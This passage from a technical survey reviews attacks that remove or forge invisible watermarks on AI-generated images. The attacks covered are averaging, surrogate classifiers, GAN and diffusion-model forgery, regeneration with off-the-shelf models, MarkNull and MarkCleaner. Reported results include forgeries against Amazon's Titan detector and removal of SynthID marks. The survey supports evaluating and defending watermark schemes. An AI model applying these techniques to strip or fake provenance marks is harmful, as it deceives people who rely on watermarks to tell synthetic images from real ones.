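An earlier version of their paper, *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), gives results for different values of *n*. The clearest case is RAWatermark, which adds nearly the same pattern to every picture. With 5,000 pairs, subtracting the estimate restored the original pictures to a PSNR of 57.7 decibels, an error of about 0.3 grey levels. With 5,000 marked pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion outputs, and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the PSNR was only 28.0, an error of about 10 levels. Sampling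 noise should account for little more than one of those levels, so most of the error probably comes from the difference between the two collections. The PSNR was already 27.2 with 100 pictures.

### How large the mismatch can be

Another set of tests happens to isolate the population difference. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the averaging attack with 5,000 marked pictures from each of four generators, as a baseline for their own attacks, which need only one marked picture. One of the watermarks was Gaussian Shading with a new random key for every picture, which leaves no common pattern. Whatever the attack added to a clean picture in that test therefore most likely came from the difference between the populations.

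| Generator | PSNR when there is no common pattern | Equivalent change per pixel value | Forged Tree-Ring marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on anime | 32.8 dB | about 6 levels | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | 26.4 dB | about 12 levels | 90% |
| SDXL | 24.5 dB | about 15 levels | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 16.6 dB | about 38 levels | 93% |

The last column comes from the same attack on Tree-Ring, which did use one pattern throughout. Forgery mostly succeeded even where the population difference was many times larger than a typical watermark. An average contains the sum of the watermark and the population difference, and the detector can pick up the watermark despite the difference. The population difference does degrade the forged picture. On PixArt-Σ, the PSNR of the Tree-Ring forgeries was 16.8 with 100 marked pictures and 16.7 with 5,000. The LPIPS was only 0.09, however,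 which suggests a broad shift in brightness or colour more than damage to details.

A small collection can make the attack look stronger. Yang and colleagues measured RAWatermark detection with the AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random marked picture above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.71 without an attack. The unpaired attack lowered it to 0.57 with 5,000 pictures of each kind and to 0.13 with five of each. But an average of five pictures still contains their faint outlines, and subtracting it damaged the attacked pictures, leaving a PSNR of 17.9. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger drop in AUC to this damage. Unpaired averaging needed more than 100 pictures to avoid most visible artefacts, compared with about 50 for paired averaging.

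### Watermarks that cancel out

Averaging can recover only the part of a watermark that is the same in every picture. If the encoder adapts its residual to each picture, the residuals largely cancel and *w̄* is close to zero. This happened with HiDDeN, whose paired average shrank to zero as *n* grew.

The earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper tests ten methods, and averaging defeated five of them: Tree-Ring, RAWatermark, DwtDctSvd, RoSteALS and Gaussian Shading. With 5,000 unpaired images, averaging reduced RoSteALS's bit accuracy from 0.99 to 0.24. The attack overshot, because 0.24 is so far below chance that a two-sided detector with a 100-bit message would still flag the images. HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature kept bit accuracies above 0.96 in the same test.

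These results are nearly the reverse of those for surrogate watermark networks, so a watermark's resistance to one attack is little evidence that it resists the other. HiDDeN was the easiest target for surrogates but resists averaging. MBRS withstood an ensemble of HiDDeN surrogates, but *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports that averaging forges it well, because its residual hardly depends on the picture. In the same tests, averaging failed on Video Seal, whose residual depends heavily on the picture, although applying Video Seal a second time erases the first watermark.

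Tree-Ring's vulnerability is surprising because a semantic watermark should leave no fixed pattern of pixels, yet the averages showed ripples spreading from the corners. When Yang and colleagues ran the marked pictures backwards through the diffusion model and averaged the estimated noise, they got rings nearly identical to the ones the watermark had inserted. They conclude that the generation process carries some of the pattern into the pixels. Subtracting the ripples reduced detection to 14% of marked pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%, and adding them to clean pictures made the detector accept every one. A semantic mark can therefore leave a residual that an attacker can estimate, which makes the distinction between semantic and post-hoc marks less sharp in practice than in theory.

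The marked pictures also need to share a message. When Yang and colleagues mixed three Tree-Ring patterns in the attacker's collection, the AUC after removal rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7. Mixing messages doesn't always help the provider, though. With more than four DwtDctSvd messages in an unpaired collection, the decoder's accuracy fell below 0.1, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

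Yang and colleagues reported that averaging defeats Gaussian Shading, but Müller and colleagues found that the attack failed every time, for both removal and forgery. Gaussian Shading scrambles its message with a secret key and a nonce, a number meant for a single use, so that each picture gets different noise. Müller and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the earlier test reusing both, which gave all the pictures the same pattern. *CLUE-MARK* (2024) also found an obvious pattern when it averaged 100 pairs of Gaussian Shading pictures, so its test may have reused the key and nonce too. The paper's own watermark left a nearly blank average and survived the attack.

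### Classifiers that find the wrong difference

Averaging estimates one fixed pattern, but a neural network can learn more complicated differences between marked and unmarked pictures. An attacker might therefore train a classifier to tell them apart and use it as a surrogate for the provider's detector. The attacker then runs a transfer attack that aims to change the classifier's label instead of flipping decoded bits, and doesn't need to know the watermarking method.

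*WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of 26 attacks on three watermarks, tested this with three kinds of training data. In every case the surrogate was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, fine-tuned on pictures generated from prompts of the form "A photo of a" followed by the name of an ImageNet category. The settings differed in what the marked pictures were compared with:

- Unmarked pictures from the same generator. This is the cleanest comparison, but *WAVES* calls it unrealistic for a commercial service that marks everything.
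- Photographs from ImageNet, which anyone can download.
- Pictures from the same generator marked for a different user. Here the attacker needs no unmarked pictures at all, only the outputs of two users, generated from identical prompts.

The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the real detector still recognised at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over several attack strengths.

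| Marked pictures compared with | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked pictures from the same generator | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pictures marked for another user | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

The attack removed about half of the Tree-Ring marks when both classes came from the same generator, and none when the unmarked class consisted of photographs. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on 7,500 ImageNet photographs and 7,500 marked pictures from each of their target generators, and allowed the attack to change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. The attack again failed to remove Tree-Ring, and it left noticeable patterns in the pictures even though their PSNR was high.

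The likely reason is that the classifier learned to tell synthetic pictures from photographs instead of detecting the watermark. Every marked picture in this training set is synthetic and every unmarked one is a photograph, so either distinction gives the correct labels, and the general look of a generated picture is probably easier to learn than a faint ring in its starting noise. The attack then changes pixels to make the picture look more like a photograph to the classifier, which need not alter the watermark.

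This also explains why averaging can work despite a mismatch between the collections that makes a classifier fail. The average contains every difference between the collections, including the watermark, whereas a classifier can separate them using any one difference, without learning the watermark.

Even with well-matched data, a classifier does not necessarily learn the watermark. In the first setting, it removed Tree-Ring marks but could not add them to clean pictures. *WAVES* found that the attack had disturbed the picture's whole representation inside the diffusion model's autoencoder, the network that compresses pictures into the code the model works on. Tree-Ring's detector begins with that code, so a broad disturbance can destroy the mark but can't create a specific ring. Similarly, in the two-user setting, the attack often made the system attribute one user's picture to someone else,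 but not reliably to the user the attacker had chosen.

Stable Signature and StegaStamp survived all three settings, even when the classifier could tell marked images from unmarked ones with high accuracy. *WAVES* suggests that the classifier relied on different features from the real decoders. Good accuracy on the attacker's own test images is therefore weak evidence that an attack will transfer. Müller and colleagues say that the classifier attack's previously reported success against Gaussian Shading also depended on reused keys.

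### Making unmarked pictures out of marked ones

Other attacks train a network to write the watermark into new pictures. An early example, *Watermark Faker* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), learns from pairs of clean pictures and their marked versions. The pairs remove the population difference, but an outsider rarely has them. According to *Warfare* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), *Watermark Faker* was tested only on simple hand-designed marks.

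Li and colleagues make the missing clean pictures from the watermarked ones. The attacker collects pictures that all carry one user's message, for example from that user's social media account, and applies diffusion purification to each, using a public model and a large amount of noise. This destroys the watermark and changes the picture considerably, but much of the subject matter survives. The purified pictures serve as the unmarked collection, so the attacker doesn't need photographs from elsewhere or clean outputs from the generator.

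Next, the attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks with opposing goals. The discriminator, *D*, learns to distinguish marked pictures from cleaned-up ones. The generator, *G*, edits pictures so that the discriminator puts them in the other group. For removal, its loss is

$$L_G=-\,w_G\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(x'))\big]+w_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_1+\mathrm{MSE}+\mathrm{LPIPS}\big]$$

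where *x′* is a marked picture and *w_G* and *w_x* are weights. The first term rewards edits that make the picture pass as unmarked. The second penalises differences between the edited picture and *x′*, measured by the average absolute difference in pixel values (*L*₁), the mean squared difference and LPIPS. For forgery the roles reverse, and the generator learns to make cleaned-up pictures pass as marked.

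The cleaned-up pictures match the marked ones much better than ImageNet photographs would, but some mismatch remains. The diffusion model they passed through probably leaves traces of its own, such as smoother textures, and the discriminator could learn to detect those instead of the watermark. The penalty on large edits may limit this problem by discouraging the generator from imitating the diffusion model's more obvious changes.

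Li and colleagues report high success rates for removal and forgery on datasets that include CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. Once trained, the network can adapt to a new message with very few additional pictures. They left out Tree-Ring because they regard it as a visible watermark. A faster variant, Warfare-Plus, skips the cleaning step and uses unrelated pictures that the diffusion model generates from scratch as the unmarked collection. This also handles watermarks that survive cleaning, but the unmarked pictures no longer match the marked ones in subject matter. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* points out that Warfare has to be trained for each watermarking method. That paper's approach copies the watermark from a single picture and avoids this training.

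### A diffusion model trained only on marked pictures

*WMCopier* (Dong, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) uses no unmarked training data. The attacker trains a small diffusion model from scratch on 5,000 pictures watermarked with the same message, then uses the model to edit clean pictures until they carry the watermark.

A diffusion model learns by adding random noise *ε* to training pictures and predicting what it added. If every training picture contains a residual *w*, a noisy training picture has the form

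$$x_t^{w}=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(x+w)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where *α_t* shrinks as the amount of noise grows. The model has only ever seen marked pictures as the result of removing noise, so its predictions lean slightly towards pictures with the mark. Each cleaning step adds a little of this bias. An attacker who turns a clean photograph into a partly noisy version and lets the model clean it up should therefore get back the same photograph with a watermark.

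Taking a photograph all the way to pure noise ruins it, because the photograph looks nothing like the pictures the attacker's model was trained on and the errors accumulate. Dong and colleagues avoid most of this damage by stopping early. They had found that light noise already destroys a watermark and that the corresponding denoising steps restore it, so the deeper steps contribute little to the forgery.

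A final stage makes small adjustments that raise the picture's probability under the model while keeping it close to the original. This stage raised bit accuracy from 63% to 90% for DWT-DCT and PSNR from 25.6 to 31.3 decibels for Stable Signature.

Dong and colleagues trained on watermarked Stable Diffusion images, then forged watermarks on three collections of photographs and one of further Stable Diffusion images. The results below are averages over these four collections and four watermarks: DWT-DCT, HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature.

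| Attack | Unmarked training data | PSNR | Bit accuracy | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ImageNet photographs | 30.6 dB | 54.5% | 11.3% |
| Watermark Faker | Clean versions of the marked pictures | 31.5 dB | 84.3% | 93.8% |
| WMCopier | None | 32.9 dB | 94.6% | 97.4% |

WMCopier did better than Watermark Faker with much less information. The comparison with averaging is less informative because Yang and colleagues had already found that all four watermarks resist it. The detector's threshold was also lenient and would accept 5% of unmarked pictures. This matters little for HiDDeN, because the forgeries matched at least 98% of the 30 bits on average and would usually pass the stricter 26-bit threshold too. For DWT-DCT, the average was between 85% and 89%, so a stricter threshold could reject many more forgeries.

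Forgery worked about as well on the photographs as on Stable Diffusion pictures, even though the photographs differed from the marked training pictures in source and subject. With only 5,000 training examples, the model memorised many of them and produced little variety. A model seems able to learn a watermark well enough to copy it even if it generates pictures poorly, perhaps because the mark appears in every example while each subject appears in only a few.

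Dong and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial Titan image generator. They generated 5,000 pictures from ten prompts, forged the watermark on 400 other pictures from four collections, and submitted the forgeries to Amazon's public detector. It found the watermark in 99% or 100% of the pictures from each collection, mostly with its highest confidence rating. Forging by averaging succeeded on between 28% and 42% of pictures and left them visibly worse. The researchers reported the weakness to Amazon, which announced an update to its detection on 28 March 2025. These figures predate the update. The team could not test SynthID because Google's detector was closed to the public at the time.

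WMCopier failed on Tree-Ring. At a threshold that accepts 5% of unmarked pictures, the detector accepted between 3% and 6% of the forgeries, about what chance would produce. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the close link between a semantic watermark and the picture's content. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging forges the same watermark by adding a fixed pattern. Tree-Ring's ripples are broad, while light noise mostly destroys fine detail, so the model may redraw only that detail and never add the ripples.

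Like averaging, WMCopier works best when all the marked pictures share a message. Dong and colleagues tried having the provider pick each message at random from a pool, with the detector accepting any message in the pool. With ten messages, forged bit accuracy fell to between 76% and 84%. With 100, it was about 70%. Collecting 20,000 pictures instead of 5,000, at an estimated cost of $800, raised it only to 72%. They still count more than 90% of those forgeries as successful.

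That success rate is doubtful. A detector that accepts any of 100 messages gives an unmarked picture 100 chances to match. If the messages have 32 bits, as in two of the four watermarks in the main experiment, an unmarked picture will match the closest of 100 random messages in about 23 bits, or 72%, by chance. To keep false alarms below 5%, the detector would have to require 26 matching bits, or 81%. Forgeries that average 72% could not pass that test more than 90% of the time, so the threshold probably did not account for the size of the pool. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether WMCopier can succeed against a detector that accepts a large pool of messages.

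## Restoration and regeneration models as watermark removers

An attacker can remove a watermark without learning anything about it. Restoration models turn damaged images into clean ones, and a post-hoc watermark resembles the damage they repair because both are faint disturbances on top of an otherwise natural-looking picture. The attacker can download such a model, or an image generator that does the same job, and use it to redraw the marked picture. Neither model has to be trained on the provider's images or on any watermarks.

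Simple clean-up filters often fail to remove watermarks because providers train their decoders to read marks that have been filtered. Heavy compression or noise removes more marks but spoils the picture. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues combine the two in an attack they call regeneration, which damages the marked picture and then repairs it (*Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, NeurIPS 2024).

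### Encode, add noise, rebuild

With a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, the attack has four steps:

1. An encoder *φ* compresses the marked picture *x_w* into a code, *z*₀ = *φ*(*x_w*).
2. The attacker mixes this code with random Gaussian noise *ε* to get *z_t* = √*α* *z*₀ + √(1 − *α*) *ε*. A smaller *α* means more noise.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step.
4. A decoder turns the cleaned code back into a picture.

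The noise obscures the watermark along with the picture's finest detail. The model then fills in the missing detail from what it has learned about pictures in general. Its training pictures didn't carry this watermark, so nothing it learned would lead it to put the watermark back. WMCopier instead uses a model trained only on marked pictures to add the watermark.

The original form of diffusion purification adds noise directly to the pixels, without an encoder. Another variant replaces the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and reconstructs the image, adding some noise in the process.

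### What the noise guarantees

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how well any detector can do after this attack. Let *a* be the detector's false-alarm rate and *b* the share of marked pictures it misses. Then

$$b\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\frac{L\,\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *Δ* is the largest Euclidean distance allowed between the pixel values of a clean image and its marked version. *L* is the factor by which the encoder scales that distance, *σ* is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is therefore the furthest the watermark can shift the code, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

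Suppose the shift is one standard deviation and the detector allows 1% false alarms. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the detector catches at most 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 9%, of marked pictures. With a shift of two standard deviations it could catch up to 37%, and with three up to 75%.

The proof compares a marked picture with its own clean original after both have gone through the attack. After noise is added, their codes follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are at most *LΔ* apart. The best possible test draws a line between the two curves, and its error rates give the bound. The appendix divides by *σ*² at this point, apparently by mistake, since the theorem correctly has *σ*. Later processing of the noisy codes cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart.

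The bound therefore holds for every detector, even one with the secret key and the clean original, and for every rebuilding network, whatever images it was trained on. In this kind of attack, the guaranteed part of the removal comes from the noise, and the network's training data affect the quality of the rebuilt image.

The theorem has three important conditions:

- The mark must be a small change to an existing picture. A semantic watermark produces a visibly different picture, so *Δ* is large and the bound promises little.
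- The factor *L* must not be too large. An attacker can't measure it without the clean original, and a provider could in principle design a mark that the encoder amplifies. Zhao and colleagues found that neural encoders shrank all the marks they tested.
- The amount of noise must not depend on the picture. A VAE sets its own noise level for each picture, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, although the VAE attack works well in practice.

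The guarantee is also much harder to reach than it looks in the worked example, because *Δ* adds up the change over the whole picture. A mark with a PSNR of 40 decibels changes a typical pixel value by about 2.55 grey levels. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so *Δ* is 2.55 × √786,432, or about 2,260 levels. An attacker who adds noise directly to the pixels, where *L* is 1, would need a standard deviation of 2,260 levels. Pixel values only go up to 255, so this much noise would completely destroy the picture.

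Guaranteed removal at tolerable image quality therefore requires an encoder that shrinks the mark by a very large factor. Attacks succeed with far less noise than the guarantee requires because real decoders are much weaker than the ideal detector in the theorem. When Zhao and colleagues checked the bound on 500 photographs marked with DwtDctSvd, the detector performed below the maximum the bound allows.

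Under a second theorem, on image quality, a model that usually rebuilds a noisy clean picture to within some distance of the original will usually do so for the marked version too. With a shift of one standard deviation, a model that fails on 1% of attempts with the clean picture fails on at most about 9% with the marked one. The theorem doesn't limit that distance, which depends on how well the model handles that sort of picture.

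### Post-hoc marks fall and Tree-Ring survives

Zhao and colleagues tested four post-hoc watermarks on 500 photographs from MS-COCO and 500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They rebuilt the pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 or with one of two published image-compression networks. Each method removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL marks (SSL hides its message in the features of a pretrained network). The attack worked on photographs and generated pictures, so the marked pictures did not have to come from the model that rebuilt them.

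StegaStamp was the most resistant watermark, and only the diffusion model with a lot of noise removed it. This fits the theory, because StegaStamp changes images much more than the other watermarks do. Its marked images have a PSNR of only 28.5 decibels and look slightly blurred even before an attack.

After regeneration, the detector still found the Tree-Ring watermark in at least 99.4% of pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. A picture generated from ring-patterned noise already looks natural, so a model that restores it faithfully changes little.

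CtrlRegen (ICLR 2025) deals with this by discarding the marked code entirely. In their survey, Cao and colleagues report that it generates a new picture from fresh noise, while two control modules keep the content and layout close to the original. A variant called CtrlRegen+ keeps part of the original code and adds an adjustable amount of noise, which makes removal somewhat weaker but the likeness closer. The fresh noise contains no watermark, but the control modules are guided by the marked picture, so some of the watermark could still get through.

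### Asking a general-purpose model to denoise

Attackers may not need a dedicated removal tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (SaTML 2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues gave watermarked images to ordinary image-editing models with a short instruction such as "Denoise this image". The models had been trained on very large collections of web images, and the researchers did not train them further.

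One target was PRC, a semantic watermark that uses an error-correcting code to choose the signs of the starting noise. The table shows how many of 500 watermarked images the detector still recognised at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Attack on PRC | Still detected | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification in pixel space | 28.0% | 21.7 dB | 0.305 |
| VAE regeneration | 31.2% | 28.9 dB | 0.770 |
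| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.8% | 23.3 dB | 0.611 |
| SDXL | 0% | 24.0 dB | 0.652 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.2% | 25.6 dB | 0.700 |
| FLUX | 25.8% | 28.0 dB | 0.775 |

Semantic watermarks therefore don't always survive regeneration. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models remove marks better. The oldest model here was clearly the worst, but SDXL removed more marks than the larger FLUX model, though at a lower PSNR. FLUX's lead over VAE regeneration is modest on these measures, although the VAE's pictures look blurrier. When the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o on some of the pictures where FLUX had failed, the combined detection rate fell to 6%.

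VINE, a post-hoc watermark, was much harder to remove. It puts its signal into the low frequencies, the broad variations in brightness and colour that image editing tends to preserve. FLUX, a model with billions of parameters, left 87.8% of VINE's marks detectable at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and every other regeneration method in the main comparison left more than 97%. But Pleimling and colleagues noticed that the signal was concentrated near the picture's edges. Cropping away 0.7% of the picture and resizing the rest reduced detection to 6.6%.

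The team also attacked SIREN, a hidden coating that lets artists show when someone has trained a model on their pictures. On a collection of Pokémon drawings, FLUX cut the tracing rate from 100% to 1.6%, so the approach isn't limited to photographs. Pokémon are common on the web, though, so a model trained on web images has probably seen many of them.

These results are slightly optimistic for a no-box attacker, who has no detector and would have to guess which prompts work best. Pleimling and colleagues tried eight prompt combinations for each target and reported the best one.

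### MarkNull and its proxy generator

Attacks can also aim more directly at the link between a picture and the noise it was generated from. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no detector, no knowledge of the watermark and no pairs of clean and marked pictures, but does have a public, unmarked generator. This generator, the proxy, is supposed to cover a similar range of images to the target.

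MarkNull encodes the marked picture with the proxy's autoencoder to get a code *z*₀, then runs the proxy backwards to estimate the starting noise *z_T*. The two are normally correlated. The attack measures this with a score that is zero when they are at right angles:

$$\text{NLAS}(z_0,z_T)=\left(\arccos\frac{z_0\cdot z_T}{\|z_0\|\,\|z_T\|}-\frac{\pi}{2}\right)^{2}$$

It then changes the code in small steps to lower this score, with a penalty if the decoded picture drifts too far from the marked one. These changes are meant to break semantic watermarks, while post-hoc marks are weakened mainly because the autoencoder fails to reproduce fine, unnatural detail. A faster version, MarkNull-A, trains a restoration network on clean pictures from a public generator to make the change in one pass.

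The proxy was Stable Diffusion 1.5. The targets were pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, or from SDXL for the post-hoc marks, with 100 pictures for each watermark. MarkNull reduced bit accuracy to an average of 53.1% over eight watermarks, but this average understates how far individual results were from chance (50%), because two results of about 42% offset others as high as 65%. The average distance from 50% was 7.3 percentage points for MarkNull and 11.2 for MarkNull-A. Tree-Ring, which carries no message, was still detected in 43% of pictures after MarkNull and 63% after MarkNull-A, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

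Cao and colleagues also claim provable guarantees, but their proof does not establish removal. It shows that a small change to the code alters the estimated noise by at most a proportional amount, whereas a guarantee of removal would require a lower bound on how much the noise changes.

How similar the proxy must be to the target depends on the type of watermark. For semantic watermarks, the theory assumes that both models use the same kind of code and the same procedure for running backwards. The tests roughly met this assumption, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 are closely related. For post-hoc watermarks, the proxy seems to matter much less. Cao and colleagues attacked 20 SynthID-marked images from Google's Imagen 3, whose weights are not public, and Google's Gemini app no longer detected the watermark in any of them.

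Six of the seven other advanced attacks in that test, including Zhao and colleagues' diffusion attack, also removed SynthID from all 20 pictures. The seventh, VAE regeneration, failed on all 20. The sample is small. Even if 14% of marks survived an attack, a test on 20 pictures would show no survivors about 5% of the time. Even a milder version of MarkNull also measurably damaged the pictures, leaving a PSNR of 25.4 decibels. Still, the results suggest that Google's detection rate of 99.72% under everyday edits does not carry over to advanced attacks.

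MarkSweep, another no-box attack from 2026, amplifies an image's faint noise and then denoises the image, suppressing the watermark along with the noise. Cao and colleagues group it with attacks that generally fail against semantic watermarks, but they do not include it in their main comparison.

### A restorer trained on ordinary photographs

The models discussed so far were trained on huge, varied collections, so it is hard to say that any test picture was truly unlike their training data. Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this more cleanly in *MARKCLEANER*. They trained a removal network on only 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, with no watermarked images, and tested it on 1,000 out-of-distribution pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

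MarkCleaner removes watermarks by moving the picture slightly. Semantic detectors check for a pattern at exact positions in the frequency spectrum of the starting noise. If a picture *W* pixels wide shifts sideways by *s* pixels, the component that repeats *k* times across it turns through an angle of 2π*ks*/*W*. With *W* = 512 and *s* = 8, the component at *k* = 16, near the outer edge of Tree-Ring's pattern, makes a quarter turn. The component keeps its strength, so the picture hardly looks different, but the component's angle no longer matches the key. In a test on 1,000 pictures, a shift of 7 pixels and a rotation of 5 degrees reduced Tree-Ring detection from 100% to 60%.

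The network learns to turn a partly masked photograph into the same photograph slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled. It builds its output from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour whose positions it can adjust. After training, it makes similar small displacements in any picture in about a fifth of a second.

Across 12 watermarks, MarkCleaner reduced average detection from 97.7% to 1.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. VINE was the most resistant, with 6.3% still detected. In the same comparison, CtrlRegen+ left 46.8% detected on average. MarkCleaner clearly still worked after the move from photographs to generated pictures, but Kong and colleagues did not report results on marked photographs, so we can't tell whether the change made it less effective.

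The network is only partly responsible for MarkCleaner's results. Shifting the picture alone left each of the six semantic watermarks detectable in less than 9% of pictures. The training made more difference for some of the other watermarks. After a shift alone, SSL was still detectable in 98% of pictures and Stable Signature in 100%, while MarkCleaner brought both to zero. When Kong and colleagues trained the network to reproduce its input without any displacement, it failed to remove semantic watermarks. Faithful restoration preserves them, as Zhao and colleagues had found with Tree-Ring.

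The claim that the pictures stay almost unchanged rests mostly on the examples shown. The paper's table of quality scores for different versions of the network looks wrong, because in four of its five rows the LPIPS value and the score from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, add up to exactly 1, although they measure different things.

### What the entrants in the removal challenge knew

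Erasing the Invisible, a NeurIPS 2024 competition, tested watermark removal in two tracks that differed in what entrants knew. Each track gave them 300 watermarked images. In the "beige-box" track, entrants knew the watermarking methods, which were variants of StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, but not the settings or the generator. In the "black-box" track, they knew nothing about the method.

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team won both the black-box and beige-box tracks. They removed 95.7% of the marks in the black-box track, where the detector still found about 13 of the 300 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the beige-box track they removed 96.3%.

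Black-box entrants could still see their scores, because each track allowed up to five leaderboard submissions a day. The winners also sorted the 300 pictures by eye into four groups: those with artefacts along the border, those with circles in their frequency pattern, those with squares, and those with nothing visible. They then regenerated each group with its own settings, using captions written by ChatGPT to guide the diffusion model. An attacker with a single picture and no detector could do much less of this tuning.

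Because the team knew the method, they could attack StegaStamp more directly. They generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used a public StegaStamp encoder to make two marked versions of each, one with a random message and one with the opposite message. They then fine-tuned a pretrained VAE to turn the first version into the second. This took under two hours on one GPU and required no pictures from the organisers' generator. For Tree-Ring, they shifted the picture by 7 pixels and restored the strip at the edge from the original.

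The fine-tuned VAE produced dull, blurred images with a PSNR of 21.9 decibels. Two repair stages made them more like the watermarked originals and raised the PSNR to 28.1 decibels. The share of watermarks detected in the track also rose, from 2.3% to 3.7%, which suggests that the repair restored a little of the watermark along with the image quality.

### Seen and unseen watermark families

A restorer trained on pairs of clean and watermarked versions of the same pictures could be useful against unknown watermarks if it learned what watermarks have in common. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind the averaging attack) tested this in *Where Does the Watermark Hide?*. They trained a network on such pairs using four kinds of watermark, then tested it on three kinds that were not in the training data. An outsider can make these pairs by running public encoders on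 any pictures, but can't make them for a private watermark.

Push-pull disentanglement uses an encoder to split each image into a greyscale code for its structure and a second code for everything else. The decoder learns to reproduce the watermarked image from both codes, and to produce the clean image from a slightly filtered version of the structural code alone. To attack a new image, the network sets the second code to zero.

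| Watermark | In the training pairs? | Bit accuracy after the attack | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | Yes | 51.4% | 31.5 dB | 0.966 |
| StegaStamp | Yes | 57.5% | 31.4 dB | 0.947 |
| RivaGAN | Yes | 63.0% | 31.7 dB | 0.960 |
| DwtDct | No | 58.9% | 31.7 dB | 0.966 |
| SSL | No | 67.9% | 29.4 dB | 0.930 |
| Stable Signature | No | 77.3% | 28.4 dB | 0.893 |

The fourth training family, Tree-Ring, carries no message. The attack removed it from 32% of pictures, with a PSNR of 26.8 decibels.

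Bit accuracy averaged 57% for the seen marks and 68% for the unseen ones, so the attack transferred only partly. Among the unseen marks, the attack worked best on DwtDct, a close relative of DwtDctSvd. Stable Signature largely survived. Its bit accuracy was 77.3%, or about 37 of its usual 48 bits, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate needs only about 32 correct bits.

Even this comparison favors the attack, because Yang and colleagues chose its strength after measuring bit accuracy on four watermarks, including DwtDct and SSL. Only Stable Signature was used in neither the training nor that choice, and it gave the worst result. "Unseen" here also refers only to the watermark, since the experiment did not test the restorer on images unlike its training set.

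### Invented detail and unfamiliar pictures

The strongest removers generally change the picture most. Yang and colleagues compared several attacks on the same six message-carrying watermarks. The second column shows how far bit accuracy was from 50% on average, so lower values mean better removal.

| Attack | Distance from chance | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.1 points | 35.9 dB | 0.967 |
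| Push-pull | 12.7 points | 30.7 dB | 0.944 |
| Zhao and colleagues' regeneration | 8.7 points | 24.1 dB | 0.705 |
| CtrlRegen | 3.6 points | 21.3 dB | 0.614 |

The settings and pictures varied between rows, so small differences mean little. But the overall pattern is what one would expect from regeneration, because more noise hides more of the watermark and leaves the model more detail to make up. Kong and colleagues show examples in which generative removers altered faces, smoothed away texture and shifted colours. Such changes may not matter in a decorative picture, but in a supposed news photograph, a changed face or an unreadable sign could give the forgery away or ruin its purpose.

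Standard quality scores can miss detail that a model invented. When Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o, its output looked better than the input, so comparisons with the original were no longer informative. They switched to measures that need only the output image, and GPT-4o scored better than FLUX. Sharp, attractive images score well on such measures even if the model made up the sharp parts.

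The balance between removal and likeness also makes published attack results hard to compare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Tree-Ring survived CtrlRegen in 78% of pictures in Yang and colleagues' test. It survived CtrlRegen+ in 31% of pictures in the MarkNull paper and in 0.1% in Kong and colleagues' test.

The trade-off should be worse for pictures unlike the restoration model's training data. The removal bound still applies to them, because it doesn't depend on the model. But a model trained on few X-rays, circuit diagrams or examples of a particular script has little basis for restoring what the noise covered, and is likely to fill the gaps with something closer to its training data. An attacker can add less noise to preserve the picture, but the watermark may then survive.

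There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The main watermark-removal experiments used photographs and pictures generated from popular prompts, which resemble the large models' training data. MarkCleaner was trained on photographs and tested on generated pictures, but that is a modest change. An attacker can at least see this kind of failure in the resulting image.

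## Why restoration networks work on images unlike their training data

Removal by restoration relies on networks that can clean up images unlike their training data. MarkCleaner, for example, was trained on 5,000 ordinary photographs and still removed watermarks from generated images. Such images are out-of-distribution for the restoration network, whatever the generator or watermark encoder was trained on. Most of the theory concerns denoisers, which are the simplest restoration models and also run at every step of a diffusion model.

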